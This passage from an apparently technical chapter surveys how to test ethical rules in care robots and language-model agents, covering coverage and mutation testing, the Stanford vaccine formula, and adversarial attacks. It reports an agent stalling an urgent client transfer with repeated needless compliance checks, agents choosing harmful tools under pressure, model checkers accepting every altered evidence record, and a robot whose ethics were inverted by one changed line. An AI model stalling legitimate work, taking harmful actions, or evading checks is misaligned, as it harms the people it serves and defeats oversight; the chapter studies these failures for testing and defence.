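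Even this guarantee depends on how the tester counts the conditions. In the published model, the rule is triggered when it is training time and the patient is not exercising. If the tester counts these as two conditions, a three-way set can also miss the difference, and it takes four-way coverage to rule this out. It is simpler to keep the trigger true and vary only the three clauses. Two-way coverage then always finds the difference, since it must include a patient who did enough repetitions and has had encouragement. For a rule this short, the tester might as well run all eight situations and save t-way coverage for combinations of conditions from different rules.

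How large t should be is partly an empirical question, which researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) have studied. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) compared reports of real software failures and counted how many inputs had to take particular values to trigger each failure.

| Inputs involved | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA database |
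|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

About a quarter of the browser failures and nearly a third of the server failures needed at least three inputs, which is a good reason to test more than pairs. The figures give weaker support for stopping at six, because failures that need a rarer combination are less likely to happen and so less likely to appear in the reports. Also, none of the programs was an ethical module, and a chain of "unless" clauses is designed to depend on several conditions at once.

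Akintunde and colleagues suggest covering combinations of the actions that an ethical rule makes a system choose between. In their ambulance example, a car might block the ambulance, damage another car, hit the kerb or hit a person. These four outcomes make six pairs, and for each pair a tester would look for a scenario that forces a choice between the two. This would produce more interesting scenarios than covering every combination of weather and road surface, though they don't report results from trying it.

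### Covering the code

A tester who can read the program can check whether the tests exercise all of it. The strictest common measure is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The aviation standard DO-178C requires this coverage for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

To implement the first reading of rule S2, a programmer could have the robot check the repetitions, then the encouragement only if she did too few, and then the physical problems only if she has had encouragement. For the second reading, the robot would check for physical problems first and work backwards. If the trigger counts as one condition, the same five tests achieve full MC/DC for both programs:

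- the trigger doesn't hold;
- the trigger holds and none of the three conditions does;
- the patient did too few repetitions;
- she did too few and has already had encouragement;
- she did too few, has had encouragement and has physical problems.

Both programs give the same result on all five. A tester could report complete coverage for either without finding out which reading the programmer used.

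The result also depends on programming style. Suppose the programmer had written the decision to suspend the session as a single expression: trigger *and* too few repetitions *and* already encouraged *and* physical problems. The strict form of MC/DC would then require a test in which only "too few repetitions" is false, and another in which only "already encouraged" is false. The readings give different results in both tests. The chance of finding an ethical fault can therefore depend on where a programmer puts an "if", which is a reason to choose some tests from the rules rather than from the code.

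### Letting a program generate the tests

De Sanctis and colleagues tested their rule set on 750 cases with random values for the conditions, and the robot's software gave the expected response in every one. The random cases almost certainly included the disputed situations. If the day has four equally likely periods and every other condition is equally likely to be true or false, each of the eight situations comes up about 12 times in 750. The test could not reveal a problem because the researchers based the expected responses on the same reading that the program used. The result is good evidence that the program follows that reading, but no evidence that a physiotherapist would want it.

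In property-based testing, the tester states a property that must hold for all inputs, rather than an expected response for each case. Koen Claessen and John Hughes popularised the method with QuickCheck, a tool they introduced in 2000. The tool tries hundreds of random inputs and, if one breaks the property, removes irrelevant details until it has a small example. For rule S2, a tester might state that the robot never shows the next exercise to a patient with physical problems. On the first reading of the rule, this property soon fails, and the simplified example is a patient who did enough repetitions, never needed encouragement and is in pain. A nurse could judge that example at a glance. The property can also be a metamorphic relation. For example, in *Metamorphic Testing in Autonomous System Simulations*, Adigun, Eisele and Felderer (2022) fly a simulated drone along a route and back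 and require it to avoid an obstacle each way.

The best properties to test are often so obvious that nobody would think to check them by hand. To decide whether a user is dressed, Assadi and Inverardi give each garment a value, such as 0.4 for a shirt and 0.5 for trousers, and compare the total with a threshold of 0.8. A user in a shirt and trousers scores 0.9, which counts as dressed. The order in which the robot lists her clothes shouldn't change the result, but it does if the published algorithm is followed literally. With the shirt listed first, the program adds 0.5 and then 0.4, and classifies her as dressed. With the trousers listed first, it adds 0.5 and drops the last item on the list, which is the shirt. It then selects the trousers again and ignores them as a repeat, so the total stays at 0.5 and she is classified as undressed. The robot would then refuse to open the curtains,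 even though she is dressed. This may be only a mistake in the printed steps, and Assadi and Inverardi don't discuss it. A property-based test that shuffled the clothes would find it within seconds.

Random inputs rarely satisfy many conditions at once. A fault that requires particular values for ten yes-or-no conditions turns up about once in a thousand tests, and one that requires twenty turns up about once in a million. Search-based generation is meant to find such faults sooner by scoring each test case and changing the most promising ones. For ALMI's fall and fire rules, the score could be the length of time in which the robot can call without breaking either rule. Under the original four-minute ban, an alarm three minutes after the fall leaves one minute, and an alarm at two and a half minutes leaves 30 seconds. A program that repeatedly shortens this time soon reaches an alarm at two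 minutes, which leaves no time to call.

The search works because the score falls gradually as the conflict approaches. If the search started with an alarm ten minutes after the fall, small changes to the alarm's timing would still leave the full two minutes, so the score would not show which way to move it. Yes-or-no conditions cause this problem more often, because help is either refused or not, and the score has no intermediate values to guide the search. Testers usually respond by running the search from many starting points.

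Akintunde and colleagues propose two aims for a search for test scenarios. The first is to find scenarios that quickly expose a breach of the ethical model but differ enough that the tester doesn't keep finding the same fault. The second is to find dilemmas in which the available actions rank nearly equally. These dilemmas test the ethical model more than the car, because a small error in the assigned values can reverse the verdict.

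### Planting faults to measure the tests

Coverage figures show which situations or pieces of code the tests reached, but not whether the tests would detect a fault there. Mutation testing measures fault detection directly. The tester makes a small change to the program or its rules, then reruns the tests to see whether any result changes. The tester repeats this with many changes, and the share that the tests detect is the mutation score.

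The table compares three sets of tests for rule S2: five that achieve MC/DC, five that cover every pair of inputs, and nine that cover all eight situations plus one in which the trigger does not hold. The original program uses the first reading. De Sanctis and colleagues report no mutation testing, and these results come from working through their published rule by hand.

| Planted fault | Five MC/DC tests | Five two-way tests | All eight situations plus one |
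|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the trigger | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Delete the clause about repetitions | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Delete the clause about encouragement | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Delete the clause about physical problems | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Swap "encourage" and "ask patient" | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Switch to the other reading | Missed | Missed | Caught |
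| Mutation score | 5 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

The two test sets are the same size but differ greatly in quality. The two-way tests do badly because they trigger the rule only twice. Their two-way coverage is perfect, so a tester who looked only at that would not notice the problem.

The score depends on which faults the tester plants. Without the last fault, the MC/DC tests would have scored five out of five. Some changes, such as switching readings in the curtain rule, don't affect what the robot does, so no test can catch them. Testers have to identify these changes and leave them out of the score, which can be slow in a large rule set. Every planted fault changes something already in the program, so a high score gives no assurance about conditions the program never contained.

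### Conditions nobody listed

De Sanctis and colleagues define the robot's behaviour as ethically respectful when it triggers none of the rules, provided the rule set is complete. A situation that nobody thought of also triggers no rule, so the software handles it the same way as one in which nothing is wrong. The team asked four experts whether any rules were missing, and one expert's suggestion became a new rule about patients who complain of tiredness while exercising. But all four were researchers in fields related to computer science who had published on SLEEC rules, and a rehabilitation nurse or a patient would probably have noticed other omissions.

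An omission of this kind damaged trust at Stanford Medicine in December 2020, when the hospital used a formula to decide which staff would get the first Covid-19 vaccines. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, stress that the formula was a set of rules written by people and involved no machine learning. According to the AI Incident Database, staff received points based on their age, their job, and the state health department's guidelines. The maximum was 3.48 points, and a higher score presumably meant an earlier dose.

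The formula put administrators and other people working from home near the front of the vaccine queue. Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020) reports that the hospital's chief residents counted seven residents and fellows, who are doctors still in training, among those due to receive the first 5,000 doses. The chief residents wrote to the hospital's leaders that more than 1,300 remained without a plan. Many of these doctors were treating Covid patients. BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) reports that about 100 residents and fellows protested at an event the hospital had scheduled to celebrate the first vaccinations, where a director told them that the algorithm "clearly didn't work".

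New Hampshire Public Radio (2020) describes an email in which a chief resident passed on the leaders' explanation. The formula used people's work location or unit, but residents apparently had no assigned location and were also young. Stanford did not tell Ross and Brodwin what had gone wrong, so the public account is based on this email and the reasoning of outside experts and one Stanford fellow.

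That account contains two omissions. The first is a missing value, which a tester can guard against by adding "blank" to the possible values of every input. Two-way coverage would then include a young employee with no location. The second is a missing input. The formula appears to have had no measure of people's actual exposure to the virus. Ross and Brodwin give the example of a 68-year-old chief clinician whose age and usual job suggest a high risk, but who now sees patients by video. A resident, by contrast, might meet dozens of Covid patients a day. If exposure is not an input, two people who differ only in their exposure get the same score, and no selection of values for the other inputs will reveal the problem.

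Some of the result may also have been intended. Jeffrey Bien, an oncology fellow at Stanford, pointed out that a formula designed to prevent deaths would differ from one designed to prevent infections. The first gives more weight to age, so it puts young doctors further back even if every input is correct. The choice between these aims is for people to make, and the people affected had little part in it. Residents, senior doctors, programme directors and department chairs could all have told the designers who was on the wards, but Angela Primbas, a resident, said they had all been left out of the decisions, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents*.

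Andrew Beam, a Harvard epidemiologist, told Ross and Brodwin that a simpler test would be to send staff the formula, ask them to enter their job, age and level of training, and see who would get a dose. Such a trial run covers thousands of real people, some with blank fields, instead of millions of theoretical combinations. Testers still have to add up the results by group, because one young doctor's low score would have looked unremarkable, while seven doses for more than 1,300 doctors would have been hard to overlook.

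## Testing rules applied at run time, including around language models

Tests chosen in advance reach only a small share of the situations a system will meet. With run-time enforcement, software applies the rules during operation and steps in when an action would break them. It works in a loop:

1. Observe: read the sensors and turn the readings into the facts that the rules mention.
2. Evaluate: work out which rules apply and what they require.
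3. Act: allow the planned action, block it, or replace it with the one the rules require.

The system then observes again. Enforced rules still need testing, because an enforcer applies a bad rule as reliably as a good one. The loop itself can also fail, for example by using a fact that is no longer true or blocking an action that has already begun.

### Nine rules on a rehabilitation robot

De Sanctis and colleagues built such a loop, SLEEC@run.time, around their rehabilitation robot. A monitor turns sensor data into conditions such as "the user is not exercising". When a condition changes, the enforcer runs a formal model of the nine rules, and an executor translates any resulting obligation into tasks. The robot switches to these tasks at the next point where it can do so safely. If no rule applies, it continues what it was doing.

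Before testing the software, the team interviewed its four experts one at a time and revised the rules as it went. Rule S1, which governs the start of a training session, changed the most. Its last exception originally dealt with physical discomfort, but after two experts commented, the rule covered a patient who wants the door closed for privacy in a room that is too warm. The robot should now ask her before acting, and two new rules deal with her answer.

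The experts also disagreed about why the robot should withhold medical data when the patient has not consented. The team had linked this exception to autonomy. Two experts agreed, but a third called it a legal requirement, and the team adopted the third expert's view. The robot behaves the same either way, so no test of its behaviour could show which reason is right. But the reason would matter to anyone who later had to weigh this rule against another.

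The team ran the 750 random cases using a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, with its sensing and actions both simulated. All the cases gave the expected response. The robot received its instructions an average of 76.1 milliseconds after a simulated change, and never later than 104 milliseconds. Evaluating the rules took 1.68 milliseconds of this. The team also generated 110 artificial rule sets, the largest with 60 rules of 20 clauses each, and found that evaluation time grew roughly with the square of the number of clauses. A set about as large as the 39 rules of an existing self-driving car example took 15 milliseconds, so speed is unlikely to be a problem for the kind of rule sets people write now.

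These figures leave out the slowest parts of a real response. The timing ran from when the test software signalled a condition to when the robot received its instructions, so it excluded the time needed to recognise a fall or put down a pan. In the faulty ALMI design, the emergency call was late because the robot finished its current task first. De Sanctis and colleagues call their small robot a worst case, but a separate workstation evaluated the rules and sent the results over Wi-Fi. A tester would also want to cut that connection and see what the robot does.

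In the smaller physical trial, a humanoid robot called ARI ran rule S2, without its time limits, and showed an exercise or asked the user how to proceed. The trial demonstrates that the rules can control a real robot's functions, but it provides little evidence about the other eight rules or about how well the robot senses pain or tiredness.

### A rule that passes its tests and never asks the question

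The 750 tests did not check the rules themselves, and rule S1 does not work as printed. Under S1, the robot starts the session when the patient is ready, unless she cares about privacy (it closes the door and starts), unless the room is too warm (it asks permission to keep the door open), unless permission was not asked (it does nothing).

Suppose she is ready and wants privacy, and the room is too warm. The robot has not yet asked about the door, so the last exception applies and it does nothing. The two follow-up rules apply only after the robot has asked, so it never asks and the session never starts. Deleting the word "not" repairs the rule. The robot then asks once, and the follow-up rules apply after that.

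This may be only a misprint in the table, and checking the published code could settle it. But if the same mistake were in the code, the 750 tests would not have found it, because the expected response in this situation would also have been "do nothing". The tests also gave each condition a random value, so some would have set "permission asked" to true although the robot had never asked. To find the fault, a tester has to run the loop for several rounds and let the robot's actions determine what it observes next.

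The rules in the running system can also differ from those that people checked. Calinescu and colleagues repaired ALMI's fall rule by adding a check that the user is responsive. Their description of the rule in operation leaves out this check and says that the robot may call for help after a fall only if the user assents or there is also a fire. They probably simplified the rule for the example, but a programmer who worked from that description would build a robot that again fails to call for help when the user is unconscious. A test that exposed a fault in the written rules is therefore worth repeating on the finished robot.

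### Three ways to combine rules with a language model

A language model becomes an agent when a program lets it use tools, for example to run code or make payments. Developers can combine such a model with ethical rules in three ways, and the earlier methods of checking apply more fully to some than to others.

| Design | What earlier checks still establish | What the tester has to measure |
|---|---|---|
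| Code checks the model's actions | The rules are consistent, and the code applies them correctly | Whether every relevant action reaches the check, correctly described |
| The model supplies facts to coded rules | The same, provided the facts are right | How often each fact is wrong, and what follows from each error |
| The model reads the rules as text | The rules are consistent, if someone translates them into logic | Almost everything about how the model applies them |

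*AgentSpec* (2025), an example of the first design, is a language for writing rules, each with a triggering event, a condition and an enforcement step. For instance, when an agent is about to make a payment, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a limit and, if so, require the user's confirmation. The developers applied it to agents that run code, control robots and drive vehicles.

A coded rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same action, however unpredictable the model may be. A tester can therefore try a payment exactly at the limit, look for conflicts with other rules, and perhaps check every case. But a correct rule can still be too narrow. If the limit is £500 per payment, an agent can settle an £800 bill in two instalments of £400 without breaking the rule. *AgentSpec* also allows a rule to make the agent re-examine what it has done. Code can guarantee that the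 agent does this, but not that the model reaches the right conclusion.

ALMI, whose trained components supply its facts, illustrates the second design. Suppose the user is unconscious, but the software mistakes a voice on the television for hers and concludes that she is awake and refusing help. The revised rule then bans a call for one minute and doesn't require one afterwards, so one wrong fact at the moment of the fall cancels the duty to call. The opposite error, treating a conscious user who refuses help as unresponsive, leads to an unwanted call. A single accuracy figure would count these errors equally, so a tester should report them separately.

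Facts also go out of date. Calinescu and colleagues point out that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot processes sensor data many times a second. A tester has to check how long the software keeps using an old answer and whether it detects that the user has changed her mind.

In the third design, the developer puts the rules into the model's instructions or trains the model on them. No separate code applies the rules, so a proof like the one about the Asimov governor would have nothing to cover. Testers can only sample the model's behaviour, and a good result on one wording does not guarantee the same on another. Developers may accept this because a model can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, including some that the designers of Stanford's vaccine formula overlooked.

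### Using disagreement to find gaps in the text

Some AI companies publish specifications that set out how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested these specifications by generating over 300,000 scenarios in which a model had to put one value ahead of another. Twelve leading models responded, and the researchers looked for the scenarios where the responses differed most.

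In these scenarios, the models violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often as in scenarios on which they largely agreed. Nobody can read all 300,000 scenarios, but a reviewer who reads 100 where the models disagree should find about as many violations as in 500 to 1,300 where they largely agree.

The researchers found three kinds of fault in the text: principles that contradict each other, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse to distinguish a better response from a worse one. The contradictions resemble the conflicts that SLEEC tools check for, and the ambiguity resembles the problem with rule S2, which has two readings. The coarse guidance has no close counterpart among the well-formedness issues, because a SLEEC rule either permits a response or does not.

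Disagreement between models shows a reviewer where to look but not which response is right. It can also come from the models rather than the text. The researchers found that models from different families consistently favoured different values, and a clearer document might not change that. Agreement is even weaker evidence, because if all twelve models learned the same mistaken assumption from similar training data, they would agree and the method would miss the fault. A tester should therefore also read a random sample of the scenarios on which the models agree.

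### Ethical theories as instructions

If a model can follow written rules, a developer might try giving it a whole moral theory. In *From Helpfulness to Toxic Proactivity*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with agents under pressure to misbehave. In one scenario, a medical agent works for a facility that rewards referrals for surgery, and it sees a patient with very mild arthritis for whom the guidelines recommend physiotherapy. Each agent has six tools, three acceptable and three harmful, and one tool in each group ends the episode. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulates the environment and returns the result of each action.

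The main comparison covered ten models and 16 scenarios in coding, healthcare, cybersecurity and finance, with 25 runs of each scenario per model. Each model's score, the share of runs in which the agent ended the episode with the harmful tool, ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.1 to 98.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. To check their labels, the researchers had people rank the tools in four scenarios from most to least acceptable. In 199 valid questionnaires, the acceptable tools had an average rank of 2.44 and the harmful ones 4.50. Perfect agreement would have given 2 and 5, so people broadly agreed with the labels.

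The researchers then added ethical instructions to the prompt of one model, Qwen3-235B, in two experiments. In the main experiment, harmful tools triggered a strong warning but still worked. In an earlier one, the environment blocked them.

| Added instruction | Harmful choices when tools gave a warning | Harmful choices when tools were blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 79.7% |
| Utilitarian | 98.7% | 56.8% |
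| Deontological | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Virtue ethics | 92.9% | 69.9% |

Utilitarian instructions appear dangerous in the first column but appear to help more than any others in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest that an agent weighing costs and benefits may comply when harmful actions are blocked, but use the greater good to excuse those actions when they work. That is possible, but there are simpler reasons for caution.

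Results varied widely even between settings that were meant to be the same. The baseline in the main experiment produced 70.3% harmful choices, but a matching setting in the earlier experiment produced 90.8%. In the comparison of ten models, the same model under the same description produced 86.4%. The paper does not explain these gaps, though the pipeline may have written new scenarios for each experiment. The deontological instruction reduced harmful choices by 4.7 points, which is much smaller than these gaps. Even with 400 independent runs per setting, chance alone could produce a gap of about six points.

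The instructions also do not represent the theories well. The utilitarian one tells the agent to seek the greatest net benefit "even if this requires flexibility in rule enforcement", which nearly permits it to break rules. The one for virtue ethics lists "loyalty, reliability, and obedience" but leaves out honesty and compassion. In half the scenarios, loyalty to an employer tempts the agent to do harm. A utilitarian or a virtue ethicist could fairly object that the experiment tested neither theory.

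The prompt also contradicted itself. In the loyalty scenarios, the baseline told the agent to serve a particular organisation unconditionally, bypassing restrictions if necessary, and the deontological version added that it must strictly follow the rules. A SLEEC checker would report a conflict between two such rules before anyone ran the system. The 65.6% therefore partly measures which of two incompatible instructions the model follows. Stating the goal more softly, without any ethical theory, reduced harmful choices to 44.2%, so a developer might do better to remove a harmful instruction than to add an ethical rule alongside it.

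The score also misses some harm. In one finance scenario, a client urgently asked to move $840,000. When the prompt told the agent that it would bear responsibility for the outcome, the agent neither approved nor refused the request. It repeated the same compliance checks for an average of 13.3 turns, compared with between one and about three in the other conditions, and delayed the transfer past the client's deadline. These runs did not count as harmful because the agent never used the final harmful tool.

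The same ethical instruction went with a rise in the figures in one experiment and a fall in the other, even though nobody was attacking the agents, for instance by asking them to play a character without rules. A developer who wants to rely on such an instruction therefore has to test it in the exact prompt and surroundings where the agent will work.

### Language models as checkers

A language model can also replace the enforcer, checking each action an agent plans and deciding whether to allow it. This arrangement has performed poorly in recent tests.

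In *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?*, Zhang, Huang and Qiu (2026) studied agents that reconfigure computer networks. Before the system accepts a job as finished, a language model reviews a record of the evidence. The researchers made four altered versions of each of six sound records. The first contained an outdated snapshot, the second included output from an unlisted command, the third included an observation that a later one contradicted, and the fourth presented a summary as raw device output.

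| Checker | Sound records accepted | Altered records accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex Spark | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |
| Fixed rules in code | 6 of 6 | 0 of 24 |

The two models did no better than a program that accepts everything. The fixed checker got a perfect result, but the researchers had written it for exactly these four kinds of defect, and it would probably accept a record with a fifth kind. Zhang and colleagues conclude that code should catch the defects people can define precisely, and they don't offer their checker as a general solution.

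Some of the defects in network configuration have close equivalents in ethical decision rules. Yesterday's record of a patient's consent is an outdated snapshot if she withdrew consent this morning, and a program can detect this by comparing timestamps. No simple comparison can show whether she understood what she was agreeing to, so a developer may still want to use a language model to assess that.

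In Zhang and colleagues' system, the model can reject a record that the code accepts but can't approve one that the code rejects. This makes sense when rejection is the safe choice. It suits payments better than emergency calls, where each additional check could stop the robot from calling for help.

In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested models on choices closer to ethics. Their agents earn points by posting memes about news events, and some of the available memes contain slurs, invented claims or calls for violence. A second model reads the agent's stated reasons, the image and the online community's rules, then allows or blocks the post.

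| Checker | Harmful posts caught | Blocks that were justified | Decisions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.3% | 66.7% | 73.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 50.0% | 42.9% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.0% | 50.0% | 68.4% |
| Passing everything | 0% | No blocks | 68.4% |

The last row is not in the paper but follows from its figures. About 31.6% of the posts were harmful, as calculated from a model's three percentages, so a checker that never blocked anything would have been right 68.4% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash only equals that score, and Qwen3-235B falls below it. Overall accuracy is a poor measure when most actions are harmless, so a tester should first ask how many harmful ones got through.

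The sample may also have been as small as 19 posts, the fewest that fit all the percentages. Six of those would be harmful, and GPT-5.1 would have caught two of them and the other models three each. A sample that size is too small to rank the three models, but the results still give no reason to trust any of them with the job.

The same models may recognise harm better when the question is simpler. In a separate check by Sakib and colleagues, models judging 92 memes outside the game called 81 harmful. When agents chose the same memes under pressure to survive in the game, they mentioned harm or risk for only 49. A checker that reads the agent's reasons may be too easily persuaded by them. A tester could investigate this by giving the checker the same posts with and without the reasons.

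Sakib and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on 3,029 decisions from the game, and it was right 97.5% of the time. However, the harm label and risk fields in its input may have revealed the answer, and the researchers have not yet tested the model with those fields hidden. On two outside collections of memes, its accuracy was 78% and 58%, still well above that of the untrained models they tried on the same memes. Training probably helps, but the lower figures are a better guide to how such a checker would do on unfamiliar cases.

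### Running the tests again after a change

The model behind an agent can change between tests, just as a grader can. Wang and colleagues' results for three OpenAI models show how much replacing the model can matter. The table gives the share of harmful choices, and each figure is based on about 100 runs.

| Model | Coding | Healthcare | Cybersecurity | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 58.0% | 76.0% | 71.0% |
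| GPT-5.1 | 45.0% | 15.2% | 14.0% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5-mini | 32.0% | 46.0% | 21.2% | 47.5% |

Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.1 improves the results in every column. Moving from GPT-5.1 to the cheaper GPT-5-mini seems to help in coding but triples the harmful choices in healthcare. A hospital that relied on the supplier's coding results would draw the wrong conclusion about its own agent.

When the language model is replaced, how much a tester has to repeat depends on the design. If code checks the model's actions, proofs about that code still hold as long as the code and rules stay the same. But the new model may use tools differently, so the tester has to confirm that its actions still reach the check. If the model supplies facts, the tester has to measure its errors again. If it reads the rules as text, the tester can't assume that any of the old results still hold.

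It helps to compare the results case by case, because two versions of a model can each pass 95 tests out of 100 and fail a different five. If one of the new failures is the case of the unconscious user, the update has made the system more dangerous.

New rules need the same care as new models. SLEEC@run.time lets people upload a revised rule set while the robot is working, and ALMI's rules can change without retraining the whole robot. This helps when a patient changes her mind about consent, but a new rule may conflict with an old one, so somebody has to run the consistency checks before uploading it. Calinescu and colleagues list as unsolved the problem of keeping formal guarantees through such changes.

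Zhang and colleagues' network system treats all earlier observations as out of date whenever an agent successfully changes a setting, and collects them again. A team could usefully treat test results the same way, and stop relying on a result whenever the model, prompt, rules or tools behind it change.

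## Testing against people who try to defeat the rules

Suppose ALMI had an extra rule, not in its published set, to fetch the user a biscuit when she asks unless she has already eaten two that day. The count resets at midnight. A user who notices this can eat two biscuits at 11:58 pm and ask for more at 12:02 am every night. Hardly anyone would do that by chance, so a tester who samples ordinary days may never see it.

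Edge-case testing looks for unusual circumstances that could arise by accident. In adversarial testing, the tester plays someone who wants the wrong outcome and looks for the input most likely to produce it. If a fault needs a combination of circumstances that occurs once in a million decisions, a robot that makes 1,000 decisions a day will meet it about once every three years. But a person who knows the combination and can arrange it will cause the failure on the first attempt, and can then repeat it and tell others. The failure rate then depends on how many people want the failure and know how to cause it, and testers can't estimate that by sampling ordinary use.

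Search-based generation also looks for the worst case, but it varies only the inputs that the tester has listed. A person can use an input that nobody listed, for example by getting a visiting nephew to ask for the biscuit.

### What the adversary can change

A threat model is a description of what the attacker can do. Testers need one because no rule can withstand an attacker who can change everything about the robot, so a test result means little unless testers also report what the attacker could do. For an ethical module, testers can usefully sort attacks by what they change.

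| What the adversary changes | Example with the biscuit rule | What earlier checks still establish |
|---|---|---|
| The facts reported to the module | She eats a biscuit behind the fridge door, where the camera can't see, so the count stays at one | The code applies the rule correctly to a wrong count |
| The wording of a request | She asks for "something to go with my tea" | The code applies the rule correctly if the software recognises a request for a biscuit |
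| The order or division of actions | She asks ALMI to put the tin on the table, and then to open it | Each separate decision follows the rule |
| The rules or settings | Her grandson changes the limit from 2 to 20 | Nothing about the new limit, until somebody repeats the checks |

The remedies differ too. A second sensor may catch a false fact. A tester can check wording with a metamorphic relation, which requires that requests with the same meaning get the same answer. The drafters may need a rule about totals or outcomes to stop people splitting up actions, as with the £800 bill paid in two instalments. The remedy for changes to settings is to control who can make them.

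Charisi and colleagues distinguish between hacking a system's code and manipulating the system through interaction, which may take no technical knowledge. Their example of manipulation is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in March 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and users quickly taught it to make offensive statements. Microsoft took it offline after 16 hours. In a program that learns like this, rewording requests eventually changes the rules too, so a tester has to check the program again after a long run of hostile conversations.

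People can also defeat a rule by making it a nuisance. Charisi and colleagues imagine children who discover that driverless cars slow down near them and make a game of it. The cars behave correctly each time, but the delays annoy the passengers, and someone may disable the safeguard. If ALMI called an ambulance every time a grandchild lay down on the kitchen floor as a joke, the family might switch off its fall detection. A test that checks only whether the software breaks its rules would record no failure in either case.

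### One changed line

In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) altered the ethical rules of a working robot to see how its behaviour would change. They used two NAO robots and a version of the shell game, in which a player guesses which cup hides a ball. Two buttons on the floor replaced the cups. One robot stood in for a human player who didn't know which button was right. The other knew, and acted as the player's assistant.

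About once a second, the assistant predicted the result of five options: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. It assumed that the player would go wherever it pointed. It then scored where each of them would end up, using the distance in metres, *d*, from the wrong button:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

A player who ended up on the wrong button scored 0.08, and one who ended up a metre away from it scored more than 0.99. The assistant took the highest-scoring option if the best and worst options differed by more than 0.2. In the ethical version, only the player's score counted. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed the single line of code that set whose score counted.

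| What the assistant maximises | Player heads for the right button | Player heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|
| The player's score (ethical) | Does nothing, and she reaches it | Points to the right button, and she switches |
| Its own score (competitive) | Goes to the right button and blocks her | Goes to the right button and lets her lose |
| The player's score with a minus sign (aggressive) | Points to the wrong button, and she switches | Does nothing, and she loses |

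All three versions use the same code to predict the player's movements, so testing the code's accuracy would not distinguish the helpful assistant from the harmful ones. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result "hardly surprising", because a robot needs the same knowledge to harm a person as to help her.

The experiment also shows a limit of formal proof. Charisi and colleagues write that verification concerns the behaviour of "a particular system". If model checking had proved that the original assistant always helps the player, the proof would still be correct after the change, but it would apply to a program that the robot no longer runs. Repeating the check on the altered code would expose the minus sign, but the tester would first need to know that the code had changed. A robot could compare its rules with an approved copy, but an attacker who can rewrite the rules may be able to rewrite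 the comparison too.

Vanderelst and Winfield consider two technical defences. Engineers could encrypt the rules, or make the robot confirm its rules with a secure server and switch the rules off if the confirmation fails. The researchers doubt that either defence would stop a determined attacker, who might steal the keys. The server check has another weakness, which they don't discuss. If a lost connection counts as a failed confirmation, an attacker can remove the rules by interrupting the connection. ALMI would then have no rule requiring it to call for help after a fall. A tester should therefore block the connection to the server as well as try to alter the rules.

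The attacker may also be someone with legitimate access to the robot. Vanderelst and Winfield mention manufacturers who build in bad behaviour for profit, citing Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal. That case is especially relevant to testers because Volkswagen's software detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. Vanderelst and Winfield also worry about users and support engineers who choose harmful settings, and would prefer robots to have no adjustable ethical settings. This would remove one way to tamper with the rules, but a patient who changes her mind about privacy needs some way to tell the robot. Charisi and colleagues suggest offering users a small number of presets. Engineers could check each preset in advance, which they can't do for every value a user might type in.

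### Do explicit rules make a robot easier to corrupt?

In 2014, a BBC interviewer asked Winfield whether someone who can make an ethical robot can also make an unethical one. He knew that the answer was yes, but he wrote in *The dark side of ethical robots* (Robohub, 2016) that he had not realised how easy it would be. He still thought then that the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks, but in *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (Robohub, 2018) he wrote that he was no longer sure. He and Vanderelst conclude in their paper that the risk of corruption raises serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars.

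They accept that attackers can also hack robots without ethical rules, but argue that explicit rules concentrate control of the robot's behaviour in a few lines, so an attacker has less to change. The experiment doesn't test this claim, because it doesn't compare the assistant with one that lacks an ethical layer. An attacker who can rewrite a car's software could make it ignore pedestrians whether or not it contains a moral theory. Keeping the rules in a few lines also helps defenders, who can read them, verify them and compare them with an approved copy more easily than they could search a whole program for sabotage. If an attacker corrupts only the planner, an intact governor may still block the plan.

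Leaving the module out also has drawbacks. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan argue that a robot designed only for safety would try to make a patient take her medicine even when she has decided not to. It might also fail to rescue someone, because not causing harm is different from preventing it. They answer nine objections to building machines that make moral judgements, none of them about hacking. They therefore offer benefits to weigh against the risks Vanderelst and Winfield describe, but they do not rebut those risks.

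They do suggest judging each use separately, which seems right here. One successful attack on a car fleet's software could endanger thousands of people on the same day. An attacker who alters one robot's medicine reminders can still hurt somebody, but a nurse may notice, and the other robots keep working. The case for a module is weakest where one change can reach every machine at once and nobody is watching the results.

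### Persona attacks on agents trained to be moral

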